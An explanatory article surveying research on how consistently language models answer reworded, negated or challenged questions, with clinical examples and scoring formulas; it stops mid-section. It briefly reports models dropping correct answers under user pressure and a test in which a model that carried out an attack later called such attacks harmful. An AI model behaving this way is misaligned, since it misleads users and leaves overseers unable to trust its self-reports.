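If a variant changes the meaning, a different answer may be correct. A common automatic check for such changes uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Software measures the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which depends on the angle between them and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Alkaeed and colleagues reject this check because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. The sentences share a topic and differ by one word, but a doctor would treat the two patients differently. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" in three embedding models.

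A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about grant funding and a second version that differs only in saying that funding "may very well be" available. The two had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Any threshold that accepted the harmless change would therefore also have accepted the negation.

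Alkaeed and colleagues instead used natural language inference (NLI) models, which label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They required entailment in both directions. "The patient has severe chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", so a one-way check would accept a variant that dropped the severity. A two-way check would reject it because the second sentence does not entail the first.

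A variant passed if at least two of three NLI models gave entailment a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions and gave contradiction a low probability. Of the 2,000 candidates, 1,776 passed.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, then checked whether each of the remaining 1,776 variants kept the exact clinical meaning, and 23 failed. A clinician who could not see the models' results also reviewed all 1,776. In a second round, the clinician re-examined the 23 and reinstated 8, leaving 1,761 for the test.

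The clinician rejected less than 1 percent of the variants that the NLI models had passed, which is good evidence that the remaining variants keep the original meaning. The evidence would be stronger if more than one clinician had reviewed them. The clinician also did not review the 224 candidates that the NLI models had rejected. If many of those kept the original meaning but changed the wording more, the final set is an easier test than the wordings real patients and doctors would use.

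### Fixing the settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes a model pick tokens that it would normally avoid. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, but according to *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), outputs can still vary between identical requests. Some models don't accept a temperature setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 judges at zero, but Claude Opus 4.7 had to run at its provider's default.

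Alkaeed and colleagues avoided random sampling. They ended each prompt with "Answer:", read the model's probabilities for the letters A to E, and took the most probable letter as the answer. The same wording then always gives the same answer, so any change must come from the rewording.

A consistency score depends on both the model and how the tester reads its answers. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when they asked the model to state them.

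The software around a model also affects its consistency. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated an identical prompt through a direct connection, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 99.8 percent of summaries the same coherence rating each time. When they sent the items in batches of fifty through an agent harness, which is software that runs a model as an agent, the figure fell to 68.4 percent. A hospital that plans to use a model inside a larger product should test it inside that product.

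### Deciding when two answers agree

Free text is harder to compare than multiple-choice letters or single numbers, because answers with the same meaning can be worded differently. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which share no words and would fail an exact match.

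Another language model can compare the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses one because fixed rules often misjudge answers in an unexpected format. But a judge model can also be inconsistent. In JudgeSense, rewording the instructions reduced judges' agreement with themselves by an average of 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about facts and 18.1 points on 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence. Both figures allow for variation between identical prompts. Grouping the ratings into high and low removed almost three-fifths of the 18.1-point drop. It is therefore safer to ask a judge whether two answers agree, yes or no, than to ask for a grade.

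Human ratings can show how well the automatic measures work. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had three small open models answer 100 prompts ten times each. They asked 2,976 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. They compared these ratings with four automatic measures, two based on word overlap and two on embeddings, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two measures put all the pairs in the same order.

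Overall, the four measures had correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the ratings, but the results varied widely with the kind of prompt. For the Llama model, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.91 on questions about short stories, but only 0.60 to 0.70 on prompts that real users had typed to chatbots. Automatic scores are therefore least dependable for the open-ended requests that people make in practice. Averaging over all ten answers to a prompt raised the correlations for the best measures to about 0.8.

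Raj and colleagues found a much bigger gap between measures. Three volunteers judged whether answers to reworded versions of 100 questions meant the same thing. Their judgments correlated at 0.73 with an NLI model's entailment scores, but at only 0.26 and 0.14 with two measures of word overlap. In Wu and colleagues' study, word overlap did about as well as embeddings. One likely reason is that they repeated identical prompts, so answers with the same meaning often used the same words.

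Neither group asked people whether two answers could both be true. "The limit is 8 tablets" and "the limit is 6 tablets" are similar sentences, and a rater could reasonably put them in the middle of a six-point scale, but a patient needs to know that they conflict. For medical answers, I would ask raters directly whether two answers contradict each other and use similarity only as a first filter.

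### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model answers three questions, each in an original wording and four rewordings. These answers are invented.

| Question | Correct | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tablet limit for adults in general | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B. Tablet limit for an adult who weighs 40 kg | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C. Number of 500 mg tablets in 3 grams | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

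Alkaeed and colleagues define three measures. The first, meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS), is the share of variants that change the answer:

MVS(p) = (number of variants p′ for which M(p′) ≠ M(p)) / (number of variants)

Here p is the original question and M(p) is the model's answer to it. For question C, two of the four variants change the answer, so MVS is 0.5.

Their second measure, ΔC, is the average change in confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. If a model answers "8" with probability 0.9 for the original wording and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 for the variants, the changes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and ΔC is 0.1. MVS would be 0 because the answer never changed.

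The third measure is worst-case instability (WCI). It is 1 if the model answers some wordings of a question correctly and others incorrectly, and 0 otherwise.

Raj and colleagues describe an older measure, pairwise agreement, which compares every answer with every other:

agreement = (number of pairs that match) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five answers form ten pairs. In question C, the three 6s make three matching pairs and the two 5s make one, so agreement is 4/10. For free text, the tester can replace "match" with any test of equivalent meaning, such as two-way entailment.

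*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports family consistency alongside ordinary accuracy. Family consistency is the share of question groups in which the model answers every version correctly.

| Measure | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variants that change the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
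| Worst-case instability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every version correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy over all versions | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

Question B shows why a tester needs a measure that requires correctness. The model ignores the patient's weight and approves twice the safe dose in every wording. The first three measures give it a perfect score, and only the last two reflect the error. If the answers to B had been 8, 10, 12, 8 and 10, worst-case instability would still be 0, because the model would have been wrong every time.

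MVS also depends on which wording is treated as the original. If one of the wordings that produced "5" had been the original in question C, three of the four variants would have changed the answer and MVS would be 0.75, even though the model's answer to each wording would be the same as before. Pairwise agreement avoids this problem because it treats no wording as the original.

Family consistency depends on the number of versions in the family. A model that is right 98 percent of the time, independently for each version, gets every version right in about 90 percent of families of five but only about 80 percent of families of eleven. A tester therefore can't fairly compare scores from families of different sizes.

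### What the clinical test found

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models, some general and some with extra medical training. All had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are very small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers did not let them reason before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the leading chatbots.

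On average, 7 to 17 percent of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the question set. Worst-case instability, which counts a question if any one of its roughly ten rewordings changes the answer, was predictably higher, at 18 to 34 percent of questions on DiagnosisQA and 15 to 37 percent on MedQA. Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, as was replacing clinical terms with the everyday ones a patient might use. Changing abbreviations and switching to the passive voice generally had less effect.

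Worst-case instability can mislead when read without accuracy, because a model that answers few questions correctly has few correct answers to lose. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest instability, at 15 percent, but answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly, when guessing among five options would give 20 percent. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest instability, at 37 percent, and the best accuracy, at 72 percent.

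Medical training did not reliably make models more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared the MVS of seven matched pairs of general and medical models on both question sets, for 14 comparisons in total. Only one difference was statistically significant, and in that case the medical model was less stable. Because they did not correct for multiple comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

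Confidence was a poor warning sign. The average change in confidence was small, between 0.04 and 0.09, and was only weakly related to how often the answer changed. Mistral 7B had an average confidence of 0.91 on MedQA but was right 38 percent of the time.

Numerical precision affected the results too. For the main test, the researchers compressed each model's parameters to 4 bits to save memory. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits instead, its worst-case instability on DiagnosisQA fell from 20 to 12 percent.

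### Subtracting ordinary variation

Most tests can't remove randomness as this one did, so some disagreement between wordings would have occurred even with identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure it by sending the same prompt twice:

effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on the identical wording

Claude Haiku's coherence ratings had an agreement of 0.998 when the prompt was identical and 0.792 when it was reworded, so almost all of the disagreement came from the rewording.

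The subtraction is misleading when a model is very noisy. One setup of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.628 across wordings and 0.630 on identical prompts. Its answers disagreed on more than a third of identical prompts, but the difference of −0.002 makes it look almost perfectly stable.

Noise can hide the effect of a rewording. Suppose a model answers "8" in 60 percent of runs and "6" in 40 percent, and a rewording reverses these shares. Two runs of the same wording agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one run of each wording agrees with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The measured effect is only −0.04, although the most common answer has changed from 8 to 6. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the difference when agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90. A tester should report both numbers and treat low agreement on identical prompts as a failure in itself.

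Tests that change a fact need a different baseline, the rate at which answers change when the text is only paraphrased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the gender-swap result alone is not evidence of gender bias. The same method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can still detect real effects.

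## How often models contradict themselves

Published rates of self-contradiction range from zero to almost 90 percent. Newer models usually do better, but the rate also depends on how the questions relate to one another and on what researchers count as a failure.

### Early results, 2021 to 2023

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of whether models that fill in a missing word give the same answer when a sentence is reworded. ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations in different ways. For example, a model might have to complete both "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on" with the name of a television network. BERT and its variants gave the same answer to two wordings only 50 to 61 percent of the time, even though they chose from a list of suitable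 names. BERT-large, the most consistent of them, gave the right answer in every wording for 29.5 percent of the facts.

Models now contradict themselves much less often when a question is simply reworded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen put logic questions to five models in April 2026. Every model answered both the plain and passive-voice versions correctly at least 94 percent of the time. The comparison with ParaRel is loose because these questions had only three possible answers, which makes agreement easier.

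Models also contradicted themselves in longer text. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had models write short encyclopedia entries, then write individual sentences a second time. ChatGPT contradicted 17.7 percent of its own sentences and GPT-4 15.7 percent.

The "reversal curse" concerns facts that a model can recall in only one direction. A model that knows Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer should be able to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded in only 33 percent of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. The gap is wider than 79 versus 33 percent, because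 GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in all 1,573 pairs.

Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as the name of the composer of a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1 percent of the time. The problem affects only facts learned in training. If a prompt states that A is B, a model can easily infer that B is A.

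The reversal curse is a missing inference and not strictly a self-contradiction, because a model that replies "I don't know" has not contradicted itself. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still treats it as a representative failure. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on facts stated in both orders largely removes it. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that even models that pass the test after special training seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

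Models can also disagree with their own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, and then called "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often a model's answers are consistent with its later judgments of them. A model that approved everything would get a perfect score, so on some tasks they also asked the model for deliberately wrong answers, and on others they made it choose between two options in random order. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 scored 75.8 percent, GPT-3.5 79.1 percent and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9 percent.

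GPT-4's judgments of its own answers agreed with those answers 95.3 percent of the time on general knowledge, but only 62 percent of the time on puzzles such as changing one number in 4×19 + 3×11 so that the total becomes 52. In one example, the model proposed 4×7 + 3×11, which comes to 61, and then judged that answer wrong. Some of these disagreements are therefore the model catching its own mistake. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) still found a large gap with a stricter test, which compares how a model scores every candidate answer when it generates answers and when it judges them.

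In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on number sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 or 7. The models' average consistency across contexts was 67 to 82 percent, and more capable models were more consistent. But the models usually gave substantial probability to continuations they did not choose, so a model can appear to have settled on one answer when it is fairly close to giving another.

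### CRTBench: five versions of each question

Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, is the most direct measure of whether recent models stay consistent when the logical form of a question changes. It contains 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewrites, for a total of 1,750 questions. The families fall equally into seven kinds of reasoning. One family, paraphrased, looks like this (the last three versions keep the rule and the fact from the base question):

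| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Rain always makes the ground wet, and it is raining now. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is dry, there is no rain. It is raining now. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Passive | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |
| Negation | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Double negation | Is it false that the ground is not wet? | Yes |

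Models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked the families by hand. They tested five models and ran two of them both with and without extra reasoning, for a total of seven configurations.

Family consistency requires all five answers to be right, so even a model that handled rewritten questions as well as the originals would score lower on it than on single questions. If a model is 98.9 percent accurate and its errors are independent, its expected score is 0.989⁵, or about 94.6 percent. The third column below applies the same calculation to each model's base accuracy.

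| Model | Base accuracy (%) | All five correct if errors were independent (%) | Family consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 69.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 77.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 93.2 | 96.9 |

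GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3 percent is far below 94.6 percent, and the margin of error with 350 families is only about 5 points, so the rewrites are clearly harder for it than the base questions. GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning also falls short, by 8 points.

The other five configurations score higher than they would if their errors were independent, which means that their errors tend to fall in the same families. A family can pass only if the base answer is right, so consistency can never be higher than base accuracy. Gu and Chen stress that every model's consistency is lower than its base accuracy, but for these five configurations, that gap alone is not evidence that the rewrites cause errors.

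None of the five models was among the leaders by December 2026. The best result came from o4-mini, which is older than GPT-5.4 but was built for reasoning.

### Which rewrites fail

GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives. It answered both the base question and the contrapositive correctly in 72.4 percent of families, compared with 84.6 percent for double negation, 94.6 percent for simple negation and 98.7 percent for the passive voice. o4-mini scored at least 98 percent on all four.

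The contrapositive may be hard because it changes the reasoning as well as the wording. In the base question about rain, the model only has to apply the rule forwards, but in the contrapositive it has to work backwards to infer that rain rules out dry ground. The two rules are logically equivalent, but even a person would probably take longer to answer the second question.

Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 failed 47 families. Of these, 25 were in the nested-negation category, which includes questions that put three negations before a plain fact, such as "cats are mammals." Three negations amount to one, so the correct answer is no. Few people would ask such a question. Without that category, GPT-5.4's family consistency would be 92.7 percent instead of 86.6 percent. The 86.6 percent figure is a fair measure of the model's logic, but it probably overstates how often ordinary users would see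 it contradict itself.

### Why more reasoning helped one model and not the other

GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose from 60.3 to 85.4 percent with the reasoning setting on high. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 percent but failed on different questions.

| Kind of reasoning | GPT-5.4: families failed out of 50 | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
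| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 4 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step inference | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Extra reasoning almost eliminated the failures on negation but created new ones on quantifiers. With it, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, all incorrectly according to the answer key. Without it, the model gave that answer five times. It made no other kind of mistake on these questions in either setting.

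Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. The answer key may also be part of the cause, depending on the questions. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not entail that some unicorn has a horn. In everyday speech, people usually assume that the things they talk about exist. A model that reasons for longer might distinguish these readings and decline to answer. This would not explain every case, because the model often gave the expected answer to another version of the same question.

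Simply instructing a model to think step by step did almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 60.3 to 61.7 percent and GPT-5.4 did not change.

### When the score counts a consistent error

A model fails a family if it gives the same wrong answer to every equivalent version, even though it has not contradicted itself. Family consistency therefore does not distinguish self-contradiction from consistent error.

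In the quantifier results, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning failed 40 families through 119 wrong answers. If it had answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions in a family, it would have been wrong but consistent, because negating the question doesn't change that answer. Each failed family contains at least one wrong answer, so if k families had all five answers wrong, 5k + (40 − k) ≤ 119, and k is at most 19. At least 21 families must therefore contain real contradictions, but up to 19 might not.

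The problem is smaller for models with high base accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini got only about 1 percent of base questions wrong, so nearly all of its failed families contain both a right answer and a wrong one.

### Negating an open question

Negation is easiest to handle in yes-or-no questions, because the model only has to reverse its answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) uses open questions instead, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that has named Madrid as the capital is consistent if it answers this question with any other city.

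The dataset has 105,048 examples built from six existing question sets, which cover facts, logical puzzles and images. Each question was negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The measure is how often a model gave the same answer to the negated version of a question it had originally answered correctly.

The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 percent (Gemma 3 27B, the best) to 71 percent (Llama 3.1 8B, the worst) of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both newer than any model in CRTBench, repeated it in 52 and 40 percent of cases. Within the Gemma family, the rate fell with size, from 61 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model to 37 percent for the largest. Comparisons between models are rough because each model was tested only on the questions it had answered correctly.

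When the models changed their answer, the new answer was in the right category, such as cities, at least 87 percent of the time. Among the open models, higher confidence in the original answer was associated with repeating it more often. One might expect the opposite, since a model with high confidence that Madrid is the capital should easily rule Madrid out.

These rates are much worse than the results for negation in CRTBench, where GPT-5.4 got 98.6 percent of the pairs right. The questions are odd, which probably explains part of the difference. Someone who types "What is not the capital of Spain?" may well have made a mistake, and a model could reasonably answer with the capital. This justification is weaker for the logical puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 32 to 39 percent of cases. It would not apply at all to a question about the smallest number of tablets that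 a patient may not take, because a model that ignored the "not" would be answering a different question, which would be dangerous.

### Claims and their complements

A model can also contradict itself in the probabilities it gives. Imel and Qin studied simulations in which copies of a model, called agents, play people who influence one another's opinions. Each agent sees its previous estimate of the probability that a claim is true, along with its neighbours' estimates, and then gives a new estimate.

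To test consistency, Imel and Qin rewrote the whole request. If an agent had put the probability that a token is red at 0.75 and a neighbour had said 0.8, they asked instead for the probability that the token is blue and gave the two numbers as 0.25 and 0.2. The information is the same, so the new estimates for red and blue should add up to 1.

On 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's estimates added up to 1.18 on average, when they should have added up to 1. Imel and Qin then tested 48 real claims that fact-checkers had rated. The sums were off by a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.25. For the refuted claims, the sums averaged 1.02 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but individual pairs were off by 0.29 on average.

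In a more controlled test, Imel and Qin used 24 small invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, and added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. All three models failed the test. Switching to the complement changed their estimates two to ten times as much as an ordinary paraphrase did. The discrepancy remained when Imel and Qin averaged 80 answers to each request, so random variation was not the main cause.

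The failures were concentrated in a minority of pairs. When the request included evidence about the outcome, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly 1. The average discrepancy across all 288 was still 0.17, so the other 73 must have been off by about 0.67 on average. Someone who checked only a few pairs could easily conclude that the model was consistent.

All three models are very small, with three to four billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading chatbots. They are more relevant to simulations, where researchers often use small models to save money and each answer feeds into the next round. Imel and Qin started two populations from complementary positions, and with all three models the populations had drifted apart after five rounds.

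### Orders, maps and family trees

A set of answers can be contradictory even if no two of them conflict. Suppose a model places event A before B, B before C, and C before A. Any two of these answers can both be true, but all three cannot. Lin, Tao and colleagues tested 12 models for such loops in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025). They asked about the order of dates in three sets of 20 items, and about the relative positions of 20 US cities and of the US states.

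They treated each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one and looked for the ordering that agrees with the most arrows. For N items, the score is

inconsistency = (arrows that point backwards) / (N(N − 1)/2)

The researchers asked about each pair in both directions, so there are N(N − 1) answers, twice the number in the denominator. A model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100 percent. For 20 items the denominator is 190, so a score of 14.7 percent means that 28 of the 380 answers conflict with the best ordering the researchers found. Their search method is fast but may miss a better ordering, so the true scores could be somewhat lower.

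| Model | Art dates (%) | Ancient dates (%) | Recent dates (%) | Cities, east–west (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 |

The strong models were nearly consistent about familiar geography and less so about ancient dates. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3-235B, one of the larger open models, did worse than the much smaller Llama on most of these tests. Unlike CRTBench, this score does not measure accuracy when no correct answer is supplied, so a model that put every city in reverse order would score zero for inconsistency.

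Lin and colleagues also gave the models ten facts about an 11-person family and asked for all the other relationships. The facts determine the answers, so the score here is an error rate. It was 2 percent for o4-mini, 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 made one person both the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another. GPT-4o, which never contradicted itself about the cities, got more than 70 percent of the answers wrong when it had to work out positions on an invented map from a chain of steps. Recalling consistent facts is evidently easier for models than deriving consistent conclusions from new facts.

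### Inside one long text

Mündler and colleagues got their 17.7 percent figure by testing whether ChatGPT contradicted itself when it wrote the same sentence twice, so the figure isn't the share of sentences in an article that conflict with another sentence in that article. They took each sentence in a finished description, gave the model everything before it, and asked it to write that sentence again. To keep the new sentence on the same subject, they specified part of the content and left a gap, such as "He; was born; _".

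ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and on a second attempt that he was born in 1960. A reader of the original text sees only the first date. Both are wrong, as Wikipedia gives 1957. In 63 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false.

The main test covered four models and 360 descriptions of 30 people, places and other subjects. Two annotators examined each case independently. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of self-contradiction, at 15.7 percent, and the small open model Vicuna-13B had the highest, at 22.9 percent. But GPT-4 wrote longer descriptions than ChatGPT, averaging 12.5 sentences against 9.6. A typical GPT-4 description therefore contained about two sentences that the model would contradict, compared with about 1.7 for ChatGPT.

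Giving the models retrieved text reduced contradictions but did not eliminate them. On short factual questions, an automatic detector flagged contradictions in 18.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers without retrieval and 12.7 percent with it. About one in six of those flags was a false alarm. Contradictions often arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or left out the necessary fact.

Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different parts of a text for later work. The rate they report is closer to what a user would find by asking the same detailed question twice. It may be higher or lower than the rate at which finished texts contradict themselves, because a model that has already written a date such as "1955" has that date in its context when it writes the next paragraph.

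### Across the turns of a conversation

In a conversation, the model can see its earlier answer, but also the user's objections. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tested whether pressure alone would make models abandon correct answers. They put 700 multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024 and followed each correct answer with eight rounds of challenges.

Some challenges were as mild as "Are you sure?" In others, the user insulted the model, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, or suggested a specific wrong answer. None included any evidence. In one experiment the user repeated the same challenge eight times, and in the other the user used all eight kinds in random order.

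Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85 percent, but averaged only 63 percent over the follow-up rounds with mixed challenges. GPT-4o started lower, at 78 percent, but dropped less, averaging 71 percent. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 65 to 42 percent.

Claude's accuracy was 77 percent after the first challenge, fell to 49 percent after the fourth and rose to 64 percent after the fifth, which suggests that Claude gave up some correct answers and later returned to them. A user who stopped after the fourth challenge would have had a wrong answer about half the time.

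GPT-4o's accuracy over the follow-up rounds also depended on how the instructions described the user. It averaged 64 percent when they described a friendly user who might not understand everything, and 71 percent when they described a sceptic who might try to provoke errors. With no description, the average was also about 71 percent.

The researchers challenged only correct answers, so the models had no good reason to change them. The models are about two years old, so the results are better evidence that pressure can cause contradictions than of how often it does now.

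### Between what a model says and does

A model's statements can contradict its conduct as well as its other statements. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a mild form of this in 2023. They told a model to adopt a persona, such as an advocate of gun control, and then gave it a conflicting task, such as writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model was supposed to follow the persona. They then showed the model its own text and asked which of two personas was more likely to have written it. GPT-4 picked the assigned persona in 52 percent of cases, about what chance would give. Either it had not followed its instructions or it could not recognize that it had.

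Such conflicts are more serious when a model takes actions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model that had carried out an attack during a test often called that kind of attack harmful when asked about it separately. The model's answers to a questionnaire about harm would have been a misleading guide to its actions.

### The rates side by side

The rates below are rates of failure, except where the table gives another measure.

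| Relation | Study | Models | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact in two wordings | Elazar and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | 2021 | Answers differ for 39–50% of pairs of wordings |
| Two attempts at one sentence | Mündler and colleagues | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B, Vicuna-13B | 2023 | 16–23% of sentences |
| A fact and its reverse | Berglund and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | Child not named for 67% of known pairs |
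| An answer and the model's verdict on it | Li, Shrivastava and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, Alpaca-30B | 2023 | 21–40% of answers |
| One ambiguous sequence in different contexts | Bartsch and colleagues | OpenAI models | 2023 | 18–33% |
| Order of dates | Lin and colleagues | 12 models | 2025 | Inconsistency score of 1–84% |
| Answers before and after a challenge | Li, Miao and colleagues | Six models from 2024 | 2025 | Accuracy falls from 78 to 71% (GPT-4o) and from 85 to 63% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
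| Five logical versions of a question | Gu and Chen | Five models, seven configurations | April 2026 | 3–40% of families with at least one wrong answer |
| A claim and its complement | Imel and Qin | Qwen3-4B | October 2026 | Probabilities add up to 1.18 |
| An open question and its negation | Yoon and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2026 | Same answer in 37–71% of originally correct cases |

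An average of these rates would be meaningless because they are shares of different things, including sentences, pairs of answers and whole families of questions. GPT-5.4-mini fails 1.3 percent of the time when the unit is a question and its passive version, and 39.7 percent when it is a family of five questions. Some studies require correct answers, while others require only compatible ones. The studies also differ in the score that guessing would produce.

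The mix of questions is just as arbitrary. Gu and Chen gave nested negation the same weight as every other kind of reasoning, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but does not reflect how often people use triple negatives. Novikova and colleagues warn that without a standard way to assess consistency, people may overestimate how well the best models perform. People may also underestimate models, since researchers often choose questions that models are likely to fail. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will contradict itself about doses has to test it with questions about doses, in the words its own staff and patients use.

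## What agreement between answers shows about their truth

A hospital that measures how often a model contradicts itself about doses learns only a minimum for the error rate. It still has to find out how often the doses are wrong, because a model can give the same wrong dose every time. Agreement between answers can be useful evidence that they are correct if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

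### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a tester asks N questions in two wordings each, and a share c of the N pairs of answers conflict. Every conflicting pair contains at least one false answer, so at least cN of the 2N answers are false:

error rate ≥ cN / 2N = c/2

If 20 percent of the pairs conflict, at least 10 percent of the answers are wrong. The tester can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers.

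Mündler and colleagues found a contradiction rate of 17.7 percent for ChatGPT. At least one sentence in each contradictory pair must be false, so at least 8.9 percent of the sentences in the two versions were false. Both sentences were false in 63 percent of the contradictions, which raises the minimum to 0.177 × (0.63 + 0.37/2), or 14.4 percent, though the true error rate may be much higher.

The same reasoning works for larger sets of answers. If three answers about the order of events form a loop, at least one is false, so the bound is c/3. The bound is stronger when all the different answers exclude one another. If a model gives a tablet limit of 8 six times, 6 three times and 10 once, at most one of those numbers can be right, so at least four of the ten answers are false.

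The bound applies only to real contradictions, so an automatic detector's false alarms do not count. If one flag in six is false, a flagged rate of 12 percent means a real contradiction rate of 10 percent and a minimum error rate of 5 percent.

### Why agreement proves much less

For yes-or-no questions, a conflicting pair contains exactly one wrong answer. The error rate is then c/2 + (1 − c)e, where e is the share of agreeing pairs in which both answers are wrong. Here are four invented models:
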